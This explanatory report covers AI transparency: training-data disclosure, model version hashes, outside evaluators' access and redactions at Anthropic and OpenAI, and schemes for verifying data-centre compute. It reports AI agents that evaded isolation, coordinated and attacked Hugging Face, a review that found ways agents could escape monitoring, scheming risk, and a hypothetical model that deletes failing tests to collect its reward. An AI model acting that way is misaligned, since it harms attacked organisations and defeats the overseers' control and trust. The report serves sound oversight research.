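Even companies that comply with AB 2013 may disclose too little to serve the law's purpose. For example, an illustrator can learn from a summary that the developer collected images from the public internet, but not whether her drawings were among them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such descriptions from access to the data. In one limited form of access, a person submits a document and learns only whether the dataset contains it.

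A service that answered only yes or no could tell the illustrator whether their work was in the dataset without publishing the dataset, much as an information barrier shows inspectors only a light. But a rival could submit thousands of documents to work out the developer's sources, so the service would need limits on who could ask and how often. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not show that it was absent from training.

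The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses about 100 questions to score leading developers on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and how those models are used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though changes in the questions and in the companies covered may explain some of the fall. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is accurate.

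In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability that 12 model developers had chosen to make in 16 public documents. He asked whether outsiders could check each claim using the material released with it, and found that they could for only 21 per cent. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test methods, and lack of access to what the tests required. He presents the audit as a proof of concept, and a claim that outsiders could not check may still be true.

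#### Is it the same model?

A published test result is useful to a customer only if it describes the model the customer is using. *Silent Updates* found that outsiders generally can't confirm this. Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, and all nine used dated or numbered model names in their APIs (the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model). But only Anthropic's documents named the exact version it had tested, and even there some results for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions.

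OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking", but API customers choose versions with dates in their names, and the report doesn't specify which dated version the scores belong to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A company can also change a system without changing the weights, by altering its standing instructions or the filters that block dangerous requests.

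The nine providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 for disclosing such changes, ranging from 23 for OpenAI to 8 for Meta. One person scored them and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores, so a second scorer might have ranked some companies differently. The finding that no provider offered outsiders a full check is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

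Independent tests could supply some of the missing information, but six of the nine providers had terms that either forbade benchmarking or restricted competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score after adjustment for questions that didn't apply, explicitly prohibited benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

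### Do developers hide what rivals could use?

Developers have a reasonable case for withholding some safety information from the public. A full description of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would help people get around it, and an account of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves steal them. The California Legislature gave similar reasons for keeping incident reports confidential, saying that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response. A company under attack may also need to change a filter within hours, and a detailed public notice of the change could help the attacker adapt.

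Public disclosure may also do less good than its supporters expect. Shen and colleagues cite research that most people neither understand mandatory disclosures nor find them useful. If rivals read a summary closely and customers ignore it, publishing it hurts the developer and helps hardly anyone. That is a much stronger reason to send the details to a regulator, who can use them, than to withhold them from everyone.

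Some of the missing information, such as a hash of the tested model, would be of little use to rivals or attackers, so fear of competitors is a poor explanation for leaving it out. A hash is a short code calculated from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It identifies the tested version without revealing its weights. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, already labels versions in this way, and evaluators can later use the label to check that a version has not changed. Publishing a hash would not alone prove which model a closed service was running, but it would give a fixed record of which version the developer claimed to have tested.

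Embarrassment is one possible explanation, since a precise record would make it easier to show that a model had become less safe after testing. Companies may also want to change their products without extra paperwork, and most laws don't yet require such a record. Some evidence counts against embarrassment as a general explanation. *Silent Updates* found that xAI had openly corrected an error in its earlier safety reporting, and that six of the nine providers published comparisons between versions that could reveal a decline.

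Developers' reasons for withholding training data are harder to infer, because a list of sources could help competitors copy a model and help authors sue its developer. In its legal argument, xAI mentions only competitors. A developer that feared only competitors should be fairly willing to show the list to a judge or regulator who would keep it secret, but one that also feared lawsuits would resist that too. AB 2013 has no option for confidential disclosure, so the two motives can't be told apart from companies' responses to it.

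Redactions under SB 53 would provide better evidence if officials could read some of them. Suppose a company redacts 40 passages and ten of them protect only its reputation. An official who read five passages chosen at random would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and the other 35 would stay secret.

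## What do developers let outside evaluators see and publish?

Some developers already let outside evaluators see information they withhold from the public. These evaluators test AI models and examine how companies control them, and many work for small nonprofits. An evaluator who sees a developer's secrets but publishes only conclusions serves the same purpose as an information barrier, with a person in place of the sealed device. The developer has to trust the evaluator not to pass its secrets to a rival, and the public has to trust that the developer has not shaped the conclusions.

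At first, evaluators could report very little. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to call the work an audit.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control over that version.

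### The promises of autumn 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators have employee-level access and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

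On 29 September, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the assessments should work.

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

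Anthropic's first appointment, Faculty, is hard to reconcile with that last condition. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

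### What the companies wanted in private

The public promises left open who would decide what counts as a secret. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

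Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

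The claims about 5 October rest on unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some reports. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it matters less if the company decides what is confidential, because it can then remove an important finding without rejecting the report.

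### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI that summer shows how these terms work in practice. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate, OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

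The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They were to establish what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

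OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and a second one, it gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search favours agents that broke in over agents that refused or did something else. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for contact with the main message board. The first two drafts of the report therefore drew on little more than a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts used for the final one.

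The investigators checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. The test let them estimate how complete the data was without relying on OpenAI's assurances, although it could not detect communication outside the board.

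The investigators still depended on OpenAI in other ways. They had too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, some quantitative detail, and context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators marked these gaps and stated at the top of the report that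 OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they explain that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers couldn't learn about this kind of influence from a statement about redactions. A developer may get a gentler report without requesting any redactions, because the evaluators hope that it and other companies will allow them to investigate in future.

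METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organization sent one researcher, who had an OpenAI escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

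OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some of that report, because it described ways for an agent to escape monitoring. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify. An evaluator could say that OpenAI had removed the details of an exploit and still not reveal how the exploit worked. Readers would then know that the omission protected security rather than the company's reputation.

### When the evidence is also the recipe

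Some disputes would remain even if every developer were honest and every evaluator discreet. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property. The overlap is greatest in records of how a company trained its model.

Evaluators want these records because tests of a finished model have limited value. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that testing only the final model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo wants third parties to examine copies of the model saved during training, transcripts of its attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves,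 the signals that reward success, and the developer's response to warning signs. Competitors would also learn a great deal from this material.

Suppose a developer trains a model to fix computer programs and rewards it whenever a program passes its tests. In one transcript, the model deletes the failing tests and collects the reward. To an evaluator, this is evidence that training has taught the model to cheat. A rival could learn from the same transcript which tasks the developer sets and how it scores them, and might train its own model on the reasoning in other transcripts. If the developer blacked out the scoring rule, the rival would learn less, but the evaluator could no longer tell whether training had rewarded the cheating.

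A warhead inspector knows in advance which measurement matters, so designers can build a device that hides everything else. Evaluators looking for unexpected behaviour don't know which page of a transcript matters until they have read it. More exact claims would sometimes help. Apollo plans to assess four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Checking the training claim requires evidence close to the developer's most valuable methods. An evaluator could check much of the claim about internal use from records of the model's daily work, which might contain confidential code but fewer clues about how to build the model.

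The Hugging Face report shows what the agents did almost hour by hour, and how impossible test tasks pushed them towards cheating. It explains much less about why OpenAI's training had left the main model willing to behave this way, because that question was out of scope and OpenAI had redacted some of the relevant background.

### The terms that followed

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that adopted some of these proposals. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices,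 but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the hidden material.

News reports differ on whether Anthropic would withhold some information from METR or only keep METR from publishing it. Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits. An earlier version of the same story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as subjects for redaction. The second arrangement would be much better for METR, because it could base its conclusions on information it could not publish.

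Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Gradual access lets a developer test an evaluator's discretion before sharing its most sensitive information. It also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since the company it is criticising decides whether to give it more access.

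#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see source code, training data, saved copies of models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had just sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI may therefore worry about giving evidence to prosecutors as well as methods to competitors, and it could call either kind of information confidential.

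In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in one very large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey.

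Apollo's terms are more detailed. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets the company block publication of a true one that only its staff can support. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

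Employees may also decide it is safer not to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Anthropic, by contrast, is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

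### How evaluators keep secrets

Evaluators can reduce developers' fears by showing that they handle secrets well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The strictest level covers information about an unreleased model, including what it can do, who made it and when METR is testing it. Only researchers on the project may see the model's answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. METR also checks new employees' backgrounds, rehearses awkward questions with them and keeps a log of slips.

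Several of METR's rules are meant to stop outsiders from inferring confidential information. An employee who confirms that METR doesn't have access to a certain model helps others work out which models it does have, and a bet on a public prediction market could reveal what a colleague has just seen. Staff should also avoid saying that no laboratory is close to some capability, except in official communications. That rule helps keep a breakthrough secret, but it also prevents some of the best-informed people outside the companies from casually correcting exaggerated claims.

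Apollo Research gives sensitive information to as few people as practical, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but METR and Apollo wrote the descriptions of their own rules. Even if a developer inspects an evaluator's security before sharing anything, it can't check what the evaluator's former staff remember in their new jobs.

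### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy protects different developer secrets, and some would make the evaluator much less independent. The last two remedies in the table go beyond the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

| Remedy | What it protects | Cost to the evaluator's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks and clearance for staff | Everything they see, against people likely to leak it | Small if someone neutral does the checks; large if the developer can reject critics |
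| Company observers | Files and code, against copying | Large, because employees may not speak freely in front of them |
| Ban on working at two laboratories, or a cooling-off period between them | Methods that staff carry in their heads | Moderate, because evaluators rely more on one developer |
| Redactions that evaluators may disclose | Particular details in a report | Moderate, because the developer still decides what to remove |
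| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | Details that rivals could use | Small if the evaluator sends the report directly |
| A third party to settle disputes over redactions | Details, if the third party keeps them secret | Small if the developer does not choose the third party alone |

Company observers would conflict with METR's request for private interviews. An observer may be reasonable when an evaluator is reading source code, since the main danger is that the evaluator will copy it. But in an interview about whether managers ignored a warning, an observer adds little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement and may stop the employee from answering.

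A cooling-off period would require more experts, who are scarce. Suppose five developers each want six embedded evaluators, placements last six months, and evaluators must wait another 12 months before joining a different developer. Evaluators who move between companies could spend only a third of their time embedded, so filling all 30 places would take 90 people. They could avoid the wait by staying at one company, but they would then have no other company to compare it with, and their jobs would depend on its goodwill. METR has signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted that the whole organisation work only with it.

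Disclosing redactions does the developer little harm, although even a description of what is missing can leak information. Rivals who read "OpenAI removed a paragraph about a new training method" would learn that the method exists. A label such as "technical detail" would be safer but less informative to the public. The developer and the evaluator could agree on a short list of categories before the work starts, when neither knows which category will be embarrassing.

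If METR publicly calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic defends it, readers who cannot see the passage have to decide whom to believe. A third party with access to both versions could decide whether the redaction was justified, much as a judge can review a trade secret privately. It would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether the passage reveals a valuable method or is merely embarrassing, and it would be another party that could leak the secret. Sending full reports to a regulator carries the same risk, but a regulator with legal powers could also act on what it read.

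Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors or dismiss them after a bad report, because their authority comes from the law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Rules on redaction can't remove the pressure on evaluators while the developer can choose someone else next time.

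## Can data centres be monitored without exposing the work inside them?

No state would give a rival's staff the employee-level access that METR has at Anthropic. Most proposals for states to monitor each other's AI therefore rely on devices in or around the data centre. But a data centre's traffic and operating records contain much of what the monitored state wants to protect.

The data passing through the building is the most sensitive. During training, the storage network carries saved copies of the model, so anyone who records that traffic could take the weights. The link to the outside world carries customers' questions and the model's answers.

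Cruder readings can also be revealing. Suppose a power meter shows six short bursts of activity in January, followed by a steady load on 20,000 chips until May. A rival could infer that the developer tried six experiments, settled on a design and began its next large training run. Frequent dips might reveal a bottleneck, with chips waiting for data or repairs. If the armed forces used the same site, a rival could compare surges in computing with military exercises. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that reads power, temperature, memory use and similar data. In a demonstration, the inspector used these readings to classify whether chips were training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model was.

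### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main options into six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement on large-scale AI. One layer relies on the AI chips themselves, two on devices outside the chips, and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they ran | Potentially everything the chips did, or only test results if protected hardware does the checking |
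| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips or servers, and trusted computers compare it with the declared work | The content of the traffic, unless the analysis stays in a sealed system |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power, temperature and similar signals | How hard the chips worked, and roughly what kind of work they did |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The violation, and anything else the employee reveals |
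| Interviews | The verifier questions staff on agreed subjects | Their answers, and any inconsistencies between them |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another, as they already do | Whatever their agencies can find, with no agreed limit |

Monitoring features built into the chips would give the most complete view, but the verifier might have to rely on chips from suppliers it distrusts. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid that expense because operators can add them to existing data centres, and designers can put the devices' security ahead of speed. But less intrusive sensors generally give weaker assurance.

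The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large covert project might need hundreds of people to keep quiet. That number could fall as AI systems do more of the research. An employee who knows about a forbidden training run may also know the methods behind it, so Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews and reports to a narrow set of agreed questions.

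Several layers of monitoring make a violation harder to hide. If two layers each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would detect it is 84 per cent. But a cheat will look for the weakest part of the system. If the checks on declared work would catch 95 per cent of violations and the search for undeclared data centres only 20 per cent, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20 per cent, and better network taps would not raise it.

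### Keeping the records at the prover's site

In a June 2026 working paper, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to tap a data centre's traffic without showing it to the verifier. He assumes two rival states with the world's most capable hackers, and AI chips that neither can replace quickly. The system would handle a customer's request to an AI model as follows.

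1. The question enters the data centre over a monitored link, and the model's answer leaves by the same link. A network tap copies all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The tap calculates a hash from each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Each hash is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it.
3. The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic. This confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The prover keeps the full records and a list of what it claims they contain.
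4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the matching records. If a record is missing or gives the wrong hash, the prover has failed the challenge.
5. The prover enters the records into an isolated set of computers at its own site. These computers re-run the declared work, check that it produces the recorded output and screen it against the agreement's rules.
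6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides, by default only the challenged hashes when there is no problem. If they disagree, no result leaves and an investigation begins.

The confidential records never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The verifier can re-examine old work years later with better software, but only by issuing a new challenge, so it doesn't build up an archive to study privately.

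#### Who has to trust which component?

The isolated environment would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and use different software, so a single flaw would be unlikely to affect all three.

| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | The prover sees and recalculates everything the tap sends |
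| Device that forwards hashes and results | Prover | The verifier compares what it sent with what the device forwarded |
| Verifier's computers in the isolated environment | Verifier | Nothing leaves unless the prover's computers give the same answer |
| Prover's computers in the isolated environment | Prover | The verifier's own computers must reach the same verdict |
| Glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | They contain no processors, and both sides can inspect them |

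Cankaya designed the system this way because he thinks rivals can hardly ever establish that a complex chip is safe. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would almost never reveal. Arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and he says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An optical splitter is much easier to examine, since the simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together.

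To find the alleged antennas in Iraq's camera relays, the Iraqis would have had to recognise every part inside the relays. Under Cankaya's design, by contrast, the prover doesn't need to know what is inside the tap, provided that it can see everything that comes out. The design still requires guards, cameras and shielding to make sure that the tap has no other way to send information and that the prover's chips have no unmonitored link.

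Re-running AI work takes powerful chips, and the verifier may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya proposes letting the verifier use untrusted chips controlled by a much simpler device. The device gives the untrusted chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a rigged chip can't fake a match. The device then compares the two answers itself.

#### What the hashes could give away

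A related paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), describes the tap in more detail. It proposes a gateway on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, the gateway removes places where either side could hide messages. Some of this requires random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them.

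A hash can't be reversed, but a verifier could sometimes guess what produced it. Many AI services send an answer one word-piece at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible word-pieces. If the rest of each message were predictable, the verifier could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and see which one matches the hash it received.

The remedy is to hash more text together. If there are 1,000 plausible choices for each successive word-piece, a sequence of ten has 10³⁰ possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that can test about 5 × 10²⁰ a month, which would need roughly 160 million years to try them all. They recommend sending at least ten word-pieces per message, or calculating each hash from many messages.

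If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the verifier can also count the hashes to estimate how busy the data centre is. Releasing them in batches or at random times, as Cankaya suggests, would obscure the hourly pattern but not the monthly total. The prover could also label its hashes so that the verifier can choose which kind of traffic to challenge, such as customers' answers or file transfers. The labels would make challenges more useful but reveal the mix of work at the site.

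Military workloads are a harder case because a challenge would bring classified records into a room containing the rival's computers. Even a very small leak could matter, and Cankaya accepts practically no leakage to the verifier. A state could instead exempt its military sites, but then a clean result from its commercial sites would provide no information about the exempt ones.

### What would 300 clean samples prove?

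The verifier doesn't have to check every record. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rule and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records break the rule, a verifier who samples 300 records has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. Each sampled record has a 99 per cent chance of complying, so the chance that all 300 comply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

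| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rule | Chance of detection if 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

For large collections, these chances hardly depend on the total number of records. A site with a billion records needs about as many samples as one with a million, and the unsampled records never enter the isolated environment. But at a site with a billion records, a violation rate of 1 per cent means 10 million violations. If only one record in a million breaks the rule, 300 samples have a 0.03 per cent chance of including a violation, and the verifier would need about 3 million samples for a 95 per cent chance.

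The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every violation it examines. That is reasonable when checking whether a particular model produced a particular answer, but deciding whether somebody used the answer for a forbidden purpose requires judgement. If the checker recognised only half of the violations, the chance of catching at least one violation in 300 samples would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

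A workload's share of the records can also differ from its share of the computing power. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks while sending little data out of the building. The verifier would learn more about such a run if it weighted its samples by the chip-hours behind each record. Cankaya says monitoring training would require either a larger monitored area, perhaps the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster connections inside the cluster.

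### Work that left no record

Random sampling can't reveal anything about work that left no record. If a state had one data centre with taps and a second without them, 300 samples from the first could all be clean regardless of what happened at the second. The verifier therefore needs to account for all the hardware.

At a known site, a verifier can compare the chips' total capacity with the work in the records. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the declared work accounts for 40 million. The other 3.2 million may have gone on repairs and idle time. But if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, those hours would also be enough for a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The unexplained hours would be a serious gap under a limit of 10²⁴ operations but harmless under a limit of 10²⁶.

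The verifier could narrow the gap by filling the chips' memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at short notice, which would show that nothing else was stored there. The data centre's customers would have to wait during this check, which Cankaya estimates would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

#### Sites that nobody declared

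Finding unknown hardware is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) estimates how well current methods would find sites of different sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The last two columns of the table show how long a single site would take to reach two possible limits, again assuming each chip runs at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

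| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detection if nobody is hiding the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much weaker | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very weak | 290 days | 79 years |

Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre looks increasingly like an ordinary commercial building, and there are many more buildings to consider. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

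The figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis of satellite images. Its software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

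Whether this is good enough depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A single undetected site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach the highest limit but three days for the lowest.

Sales records can partly make up for what satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. New chips should be easier to track because only a few companies can make them, so the search for hidden hardware would matter most when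 an agreement begins.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to registering chips than to checking what they compute. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips less sensitive than a record of how the chips are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register would still reveal how much computing power a country could mobilise, and even a country willing to reveal this could not easily prove that its register was complete.

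### When a record doesn't match

A check can fail because the prover cheated, because the checking software misjudged an unusual case, or because a cosmic ray changed a bit in a computer's memory, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cankaya warns that if the two sides excused every anomaly, a cheating prover could dismiss real violations as faults. If the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

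If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, an honest prover that faces 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of at least one. With a 300-check audit every month, it would average between three and four false alarms a year. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily.

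False alarms also threaten the prover's secrets. To show that an anomaly was innocent, the prover may have to reveal more about its hardware, software or customers than the original check required. A hostile verifier would therefore benefit from a system that often went wrong. Even a blocked result can reveal one bit of information, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

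Many false alarms could come from the way AI chips do arithmetic. Chips round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The same model may therefore give a different answer on different hardware, even when everybody is honest. Cankaya would have the prover record the type of chip, the software version, how many requests the model handled together, and other details that affect the rounding. The isolated computers could then reproduce the calculation exactly.

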